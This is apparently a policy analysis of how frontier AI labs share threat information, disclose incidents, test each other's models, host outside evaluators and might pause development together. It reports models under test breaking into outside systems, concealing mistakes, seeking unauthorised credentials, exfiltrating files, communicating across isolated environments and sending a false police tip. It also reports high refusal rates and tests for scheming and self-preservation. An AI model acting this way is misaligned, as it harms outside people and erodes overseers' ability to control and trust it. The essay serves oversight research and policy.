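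The Forum first tested the idea on material that companies had already published, notifying researchers at other member firms about several jailbreaks from Anthropic and about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The May brief says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but does not describe any.

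The public record does not show even roughly how many warnings the six companies exchanged, or whether every member contributed. A company could sign the agreement and read the others' warnings without sending any of its own, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

The Frontier Model Forum has good reason to keep the warnings secret, since a published jailbreak would help attackers. But it could safely publish yearly figures: how many warnings members sent in each category, how many members sent at least one, how long they typically took, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. In a February update, the Forum promised to say more about its new resources later in the year, but in September that update was still the latest item in the news list on its website.

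### What a company gains or loses by sharing

A company's incentive to share depends heavily on what it knows:

| What the company knows | Main cost of telling rivals | Main benefit to the company | What it will probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is attacking its models | A little staff time | Similar warnings in return | Share early |
| Its own model caused an accident | Blame, lawsuits and attention from regulators | Credit for candour, and lessons in return | Share late, or after a rival has gone first |
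| An unreleased model has a dangerous capability | Rivals learn how far ahead it is | Help in preparing defences | Share in general terms, or close to release |

Suppose that a warning about an attacker takes the sender 1 unit of effort and saves each of the five other member companies 3 units. If all six send one warning, each puts in 1 unit and saves 15. A company could avoid its 1 unit of effort by sending nothing, but it would gain so little that even a small risk of annoying the others should deter it.

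Now suppose that a report of an accident saves each recipient 10 but costs the sender 30. If each company reports one accident, each loses 30 and gains 50. But a company that expects to report two accidents while each rival reports one would lose 60 to gain 50, so it would rather stay out. The companies with the most to teach the others are therefore the most likely to stay out. Warnings about attackers have less of this problem, because frequent attacks don't show that a company has been careless.

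Sharing news about capabilities poses a different problem, because rivals who learn that a lab is close behind or far ahead may change their own pace. In some of the race models described earlier, that knowledge makes disaster more likely. Companies publicise capabilities when it helps them sell a product, so they have most reason to keep quiet about unreleased models and how they built them.

The Forum's account of its information sharing fits these predictions. Its examples are mostly vulnerabilities and defences, and none is a finding about what an unreleased model can do. This is weak evidence, however, because the Forum would have security reasons not to describe such a finding even if a member had shared one.

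### Sharing to detect distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers the covert distillation of someone else's model, often in breach of the owner's terms of use. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts by Chinese competitors.

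Given their incentives, the three companies could be expected to share this kind of information. It concerns outsiders, they lose little by sharing it, and copying hurts all three.

Sharing also helps providers detect suspicious activity that is spread across several of them. In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale and deliberately spreading their requests across several providers to avoid detection. Suppose that each provider investigates any customer who sends more than 100,000 suspicious requests a month. A company that splits 240,000 requests equally among three providers sends 80,000 to each and triggers no investigation. If the providers compare their records, they can see the total. The agencies recommended that model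 providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare records.

The Forum argues that distillation is a safety risk because it copies a model's capabilities but not necessarily its safeguards. A copied model may be good at finding flaws in software but have little of the training that made the original refuse to help attackers. If the copier releases it openly, anyone can use it. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without a parallel effort against distillation.

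But the companies would want to stop even harmless copying, because it lets a competitor build a similar product at much lower cost. The agencies' list of what Chinese companies extracted includes legal work, creative writing and customer-service dialogue, none of which is especially dangerous. It also includes software engineering and the use of AI agents, which matter more for cyberattacks. The advisory repeatedly refers to proprietary capabilities and describes the copying as a threat to American technological leadership.

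Both motives are probably real, and they lead to the same action. The collaboration shows that rivals can set up an exchange when it also protects their revenue, but it is weak evidence of what they would do for safety alone. Stronger evidence would be the companies watching most closely for the extraction of dangerous skills, regardless of their commercial value. If missing safeguards are the main worry, the companies could also offer Chinese developers their safety tests and methods. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, but has not named any.

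There is no public evidence that the exchange has reduced distillation. The agencies alleged that by mid-2026 Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that spring. Some copying therefore seems to have continued after the companies began working together, although there might have been more if they hadn't.

### When the labs' own models did the damage

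The accidents of 2026 tested the labs' willingness to share information that hurts them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not known about the intrusion for several days.

Anthropic started checking its own records on 23 July, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). It reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. It notified all three organisations. Two had not noticed the access, according to *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

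Further cases soon became public. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. CNN reported a case involving Meta in August, and The Indian Express reported one involving Google in September. Both companies confirmed that their models had entered outside systems.

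| Public in 2026 | Whose models | What happened | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Entered Hugging Face's systems during tests | OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Entered three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic's announcement |
| Early August | Anthropic and OpenAI | Attacked real people and organisations during government tests | The UK testers |
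| August | Meta | Entered another company's systems during a test | Press reports, which Meta confirmed |
| September | Google | Entered three companies' systems | Press reports, which Google confirmed |
| 16 September | OpenAI | Six further cases of misbehaviour | OpenAI's announcement |

Governments learned of the incidents unevenly. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

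It is unclear whether OpenAI privately warned its rivals before 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the company's review as a response to the incident that OpenAI had disclosed, and encourages other labs to conduct their own. If a private warning reached Anthropic earlier, it apparently did not prompt a review on this scale, but the public announcement prompted one within two days. The announcement also reached SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, to whom a warning through the Forum's channel would not have gone.

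The order of events fits the prediction that companies will report accidents after a rival has gone first. Once OpenAI had taken the initial criticism, the next company had less to lose by coming forward. Staying silent also became riskier, because journalists and security researchers were now looking for similar cases.

But the other labs may not have known about their incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers quickly found incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic published its cases a week after it began looking, so it was probably not trying to hide them. If ignorance was the main problem, a prompt warning about what to look for would have done more to bring these cases out sooner than legal protection for companies that disclose incidents, which would have done little.

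OpenAI's later disclosures are harder to explain by ignorance alone. On 16 September it described six more cases, in which models concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they were not authorised to use, uploaded files to public websites or communicated between training environments that were supposed to be separate. The earliest dated from October 2025, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI partly blamed security controls that were too weak to catch such behaviour, so it may not have found every case when it happened.

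The Forum's May brief recommends voluntary sharing for lesser events like these. The Forum argues that not every near miss should trigger a formal report to a government, but that such events may still hold lessons for safety. The public does not know whether OpenAI noticed the first case in October and told the other members. If it did, they had about nine months to check their own systems before the Hugging Face breach.

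The agreement does not neatly cover such cases either. Its "threats" are dangers to a model, but in July the danger came from the model. Such an accident could count as a capability of concern, since that category includes autonomy and cyberattacks, but the company would then have to reveal something about the model involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the breach mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. Rivals can therefore learn from an honest accident report how advanced a lab's models are.

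### What changed after the disclosures

Anthropic suspended all cybersecurity tests that could reach the public internet while it added safeguards. OpenAI introduced a procedure under which any employee can report a suspected case to its safety and alignment teams. The company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It set no deadline for larger investigations, which generally cover complex cases involving third parties. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably be in that group, so other labs could wait longest to learn about the most serious incidents. OpenAI said it might issue an initial notice before it finished investigating. An early notice would be more useful to other labs than a complete report months later, even if it only identified which of their own systems to check.

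More disclosures followed in the autumn. OpenAI reported that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no evidence that they had compromised any. Anthropic reported that a model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, also told the Canadian government on 28 September about apparently failed attempts to hack its national archives in May and June. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

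The published cases are a small selection. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that, by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may be trivial, but the companies mostly decide which ones the public hears about. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

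### How aviation and cybersecurity share warnings

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. It has three features that encourage them to be honest:

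- The recipient is neutral. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system. The aviation regulator first tried to run it, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them.
- NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to a public database.
- People who report get limited immunity. The regulator will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

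Cybersecurity uses a different model, in which banks, hospitals, electricity companies and others belong to information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that pass warnings about attackers among companies in the same sector. The centres mark each warning with a standard label showing how widely the recipient may share it. The US agencies' advisory on distillation carries the least restrictive label, which lets anyone share it. A 2015 US law protected companies that followed certain rules from lawsuits for sharing technical details of attacks. Congress gave that law an expiry date, and it lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

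| | Aviation reporting system | Cyber-threat centres | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Companies | Companies |
| Who receives the report | NASA | A body that serves the sector | An industry body that its members fund and oversee |
| Identities | NASA removes them | Some centres accept anonymous reports | No published rule |
| Legal protection | Limited immunity from penalties | Protection from some lawsuits under the 2015 law | Rules agreed among members, with no immunity from regulators |
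| What the public gets | A searchable database | Some public alerts | General progress updates |

The Forum closely resembles a cyber-threat centre, a design that suits warnings about jailbreaks and distillation but not reports of accidents. A lab that reports an accident has to trust a body that its competitors help to run, and it gets no protection against action by regulators or by the people its model harmed.

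The Forum's May brief acknowledges that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. It warns governments against sharing schemes that automatically impose a duty to report on participants. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under competition and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish information they give it voluntarily. The GovAI brief also recommends that governments test "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, but alongside compulsory reporting of near misses and independent investigations of serious cases.

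The Forum's members would benefit from lighter liability, so its advice deserves some scepticism. But the protection can be narrow, as it is in aviation. Under similar rules, a lab would be protected if it reported that a model under test had reached the internet without entering anyone's systems, but not if the model had broken into Hugging Face.

The source of a report would be harder to hide than it is at NASA, which receives reports from a very large number of people. The Forum has six members, so a detailed description of a model's behaviour could easily reveal its developer. A neutral body could wait until at least three labs had reported similar problems and then publish the common lesson, though that would be too slow for an urgent danger.

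An exchange among six large developers would also miss many incidents involving open models, because anyone can run these models on their own computers. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. They argue for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents.

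AI companies could more easily copy aviation's practice of taking reports from individuals. An airline's management cannot stop a pilot from writing to NASA. OpenAI employees who think an incident should be made public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them, but the company still makes the final decision. If employees of AI companies could report near misses to a neutral body, other companies could receive a useful warning even when the company involved was reluctant to share it.

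## Testing rivals' models and letting evaluators in

Most of what the public knows about the accidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. A lab that is deciding whether to match a rival's restraint needs better evidence than the rival's word, and it needs it soon, because cooperation gets harder to sustain the longer cheating goes unnoticed. Four kinds of checker could supply it:

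| Checker | What it can usually see | Why it would look hard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything | It needs to know its own risks | It can overlook bad news or keep it quiet |
| A rival | The model, through the access that customers get | It gains from finding faults | It cannot see the company's records |
| An outsider the company engages | Whatever the company agrees to show | Its reputation depends on it | The company can end the arrangement |
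| A government | Whatever the law or the company allows | It answers to the public | It may lack staff who know the systems well |

A company has the best view of its own tests, but it can still miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests found the three break-ins that it announced in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, they found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. METR's request had therefore helped to uncover an incident before METR read any transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

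Government testers can find problems too, but their tests sometimes affect people outside them. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

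### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the first major cross-evaluation, and they published their results together on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT.

Each company ran its internal tests, largely unchanged, on the other's models. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, as a customer would. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

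OpenAI tested whether the models followed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made things up, or schemed (secretly worked against the people they were supposed to serve). According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic's evaluation included checks for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and oversight.

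| Behaviour | Tester | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Obeying the developer when a user pushes the other way | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini scored higher than the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to fool |
| Answering factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors |
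| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models |
| Alignment across most measures | Anthropic | o3 did better than Opus 4 |

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned, but that some of OpenAI's models gave detailed instructions for making drugs. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, compares o3 with Opus 4.

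The factual questions show why rivals may disagree about which model is safer. A model that refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong is right half the time when it answers. So is a model that refuses 10 and gets 45 of the other 90 wrong, but it gives three times as many correct answers and three times as many false ones. OpenAI credited the Claude models with awareness of their own uncertainty, but complained that refusing so often made them less useful and that their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

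OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude handled conflicting instructions better than OpenAI's own models, and Anthropic ranked OpenAI's o3 above its own flagship model. These results are some evidence against the worry that each company would design tests to embarrass its competitor.

Tests built for one company's models may also fit another's poorly. OpenAI's testers had developed some of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI models, then replayed them word for word on Claude, so they could have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. The software that graded the jailbreak tests also made mistakes, and more of them on the Claude models. In one test, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away old people, people with disabilities and families with babies. Opus 4 responded with lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but the grader marked this as a failure. After checking many such cases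 by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on that test.

OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better. It had also designed its tests to be difficult, so the results do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The same is true of Anthropic's simulated scenarios.

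No launch depended on the results, since all the models tested were already on sale and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the reports came out. The companies do not appear to have published a second round, although OpenAI had found the tests fairly easy to run.

In related work, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, used more than 300,000 scenarios to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic reported that the models often responded very differently when two principles conflicted, even when they came from the same company. Anyone who can buy access to a model can do this sort of research without the rival's cooperation. The rival's consent adds the chance to test with safeguards off, and possibly before release.

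METR was given deeper access for a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 of the risk that AI agents could go rogue within the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four competitors would be much less willing to give one another that access.

### A model's behaviour and a company's conduct

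Cross-evaluation tests a model's behavior, but most of the promises labs make to each other concern company conduct, so a rival could test a model for months without finding out whether its developer had kept those promises. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning was visible in its training records. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed would have been in messages and meetings. To check conduct, someone has to see dates, logs and decisions, and talk to the people involved.

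Tests of behaviour also can't show the limits of a model that is too capable for them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, a judgement based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. As it becomes harder to write tests that a model fails, evaluators have to rely more on what the company knows.

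Testing a rival's model may not show whether the rival is keeping its side of a bargain. A company that skipped the tests it promised to run could be lucky and still have a model that looks fine. Labs checking for compliance need to catch that company, rather than a careful one that trained a model that misbehaves but reported it promptly.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In September, Anthropic promised offices, badges and laptops to embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to check a company's conduct. In his essay that month, Amodei said they should verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models. He called embedding evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

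An embedded evaluator can check more than an ordinary reviewer can. For example, a lab might promise to hold back a model until its safeguards pass a test, then report that they passed. A visiting reviewer reads the report, but an embedded evaluator can also look up when the test took place, whether the safeguards had failed an earlier version of the test, and whether the model that customers now use is the one the lab tested. If the records are unclear, the evaluator can ask the engineer in person.

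By mid-October, Anthropic had let in six METR staff and given them company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it was also working with the biological risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

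The other labs have been less specific. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow suit, but in the promise ABC News reported, he did not name an evaluator, set a starting date or grant a right to publish. Elon Musk endorsed the essay with the words "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through, as Berkowitz recounts. Neither statement committed a company to hosting evaluators. The White House Accord requires all six signatories to have an external auditor, but they could meet that requirement while giving the auditor far less access than METR has.

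### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show what different levels of access can achieve. Both concern the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic defends eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. It acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

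*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, but METR had agreed to the review before the embedding arrangement began. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

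Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will stop applying as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

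The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, a reviewer who sees only a company's report, like a referee of a scientific paper, can find gaps in the reasoning but has to take the data on trust. The report would not have included anything that Anthropic's monitoring had missed.

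Sixteen days later METR published a review of another section, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. This time it had seen the private report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

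*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A doubling is Anthropic's own test for dramatic acceleration. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the estimate was to that threshold.

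METR's deeper access came with more secrecy. In October it saw one document and published its whole review. In November it saw much more, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the key evidence out of METR's published assessment of AI-assisted research. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and a second expert should look at evidence like that.

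### Can evaluators be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the AI blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties that are too close. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

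Anthropic's stated criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but not friends. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The two autumn reviews were also critical, but both accepted that the overall risk was low. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who concluded that it should stop a launch.

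Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is more worried about money. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who sit beside its staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for those jobs, while evaluators on equal pay would depend for their income on people invested in the company's success. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Barring Anthropic from hiring evaluators for, say, two years after they leave would reduce the first problem, but it would also deter some good people from becoming evaluators.

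Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because the government places supervisors inside banks and can fine a bank that obstructs them. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this, since in November he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Until a law passes, a lab that removed its evaluators would suffer only embarrassment, though its rivals would at least notice.

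The staffing objection looks serious given the amount of material. Six people who each read 200 transcripts every working day would need about 30 years to get through the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged in its search. Reading a random sample would be faster but could easily miss rare events. If 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts contained no break-in, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all transcripts did. That could still leave nearly 481,000 transcripts with break-ins among the full 481 million, and Anthropic's search turned up only four incidents. Evaluators looking for rare events will therefore have to use AI to search, as Anthropic did with Claude. If they also use Claude, the check will depend partly on the model under suspicion, so it would be sensible to repeat the search with another developer's model.

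### Secrecy and missing standards

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a strong critic of secrecy, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they assess. It would also help rival labs learn from each other, since sharing information privately has proved very difficult and their researchers mostly rely on public documents.

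Anthropic replies that some of the redacted information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That may well be correct, although the argument also suits a company with secrets to protect. Evidence about how AI speeds up research, for example, probably hints at how to do it. A second evaluator with no connection to METR could review the redacted material and report whether it reached the same conclusions. That would give rivals more reason to believe the result without showing them the methods.

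Evaluators also lack agreed standards to check against. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled". Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its developers. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and produce new evidence.

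Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, fears that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on standards for everyone else. His company competes with those labs, but the concern is reasonable, particularly if the same labs also choose the evaluators.

Cotra's objection applies most strongly to judgements about risk, but much of a company's conduct is easier to check. Evaluators can establish without a theory of alignment whether Anthropic observed the 14-day waiting period it announced in November, whether a lab ran the tests in its safety framework before a launch, or how long it knew about an incident before telling anyone. Rivals considering a matching promise would learn a good deal from those answers, which a lab could publish without revealing how it trains its models.

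## Agreements to slow down or pause together

An evaluator with access to a lab's records can check whether the lab ran its safety tests on time. Checking whether the lab has slowed down also requires a definition of "slower", which the labs have not agreed on. By early December 2026, the heads of the leading US labs had called for a slower pace, but the labs had not publicly accepted any common limit.

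### What an agreement has to settle

A coordinated pause, in which developers stop some of their work altogether, is the extreme case of a coordinated slowdown. Either one needs six parts:

- The trigger starts it. This could be a date, a failed safety test or an accident.
- The scope settles which companies and which work it covers. It might cover training new models, for example, but not serving existing ones to customers.
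- The limit is what participants may not exceed, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a capability test.
- The check lets participants find out whether the others are complying.
- The condition for resuming tells them when they may go back to full speed.
- An arbiter decides disputes, for instance over whether a model really failed a test.

One weak part can undo an agreement to pause. If the agreement has no condition for resuming, the pause will probably last only until the most impatient company quits. If there is no arbiter, a company accused of cheating can deny it, and its rivals must then either tolerate the breach or abandon the agreement.

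### Coordinated pausing, step by step

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme in which a test result is the trigger. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
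3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the danger threshold, so that the model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

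Participants in the scheme could not openly release frontier model weights, because a company cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme lets developers continue until a model fails, but each new failure starts another pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that companies pause | Who decides when they resume |
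|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

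With voluntary pausing, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers can press them to stop. This needs no contract or law, but a company can design its tests so that its models pass. Alaga and Schuett prefer the other three versions.

In a pausing agreement, developers sign a contract with one another and appoint an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts. A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership, so each company would deal with the Forum rather than its competitors. Alaga and Schuett urged the Forum to do this, but the Forum's published entry requirements do not include this condition.

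"Coordinated Pausing" suggests that a mutual auditor would strike the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, authorises it to warn the others, and promises to pause if any developer's model fails the auditor's tests. All the models then face the same tests and thresholds. But developers would have to trust one organisation with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. If they used several auditors instead, a company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause so that it could catch up.

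In 2023 only the group now called METR seemed able to do the testing. It has since tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, so this version is more practical than it was. None of those companies has yet publicly promised to stop work when METR reports a failure at one of the others.

The paper sets no danger threshold and does not define which models are "similar". Both gaps would have mattered after July's break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed the highest danger threshold in its own safety policy, at which it had pledged to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm this, though it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. Under the mutual-auditor version, the auditor would have decided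 whether OpenAI had crossed the threshold. Google and Anthropic would then have had to work out which of their own models were similar to a prototype they had never seen.

### From a petition to a plan

In June 2026, within about a week of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI called for a way to slow down together. OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

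Employees of the labs followed on 28 July with a short public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they wrote, but society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

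*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, almost half, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. OpenAI employed 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

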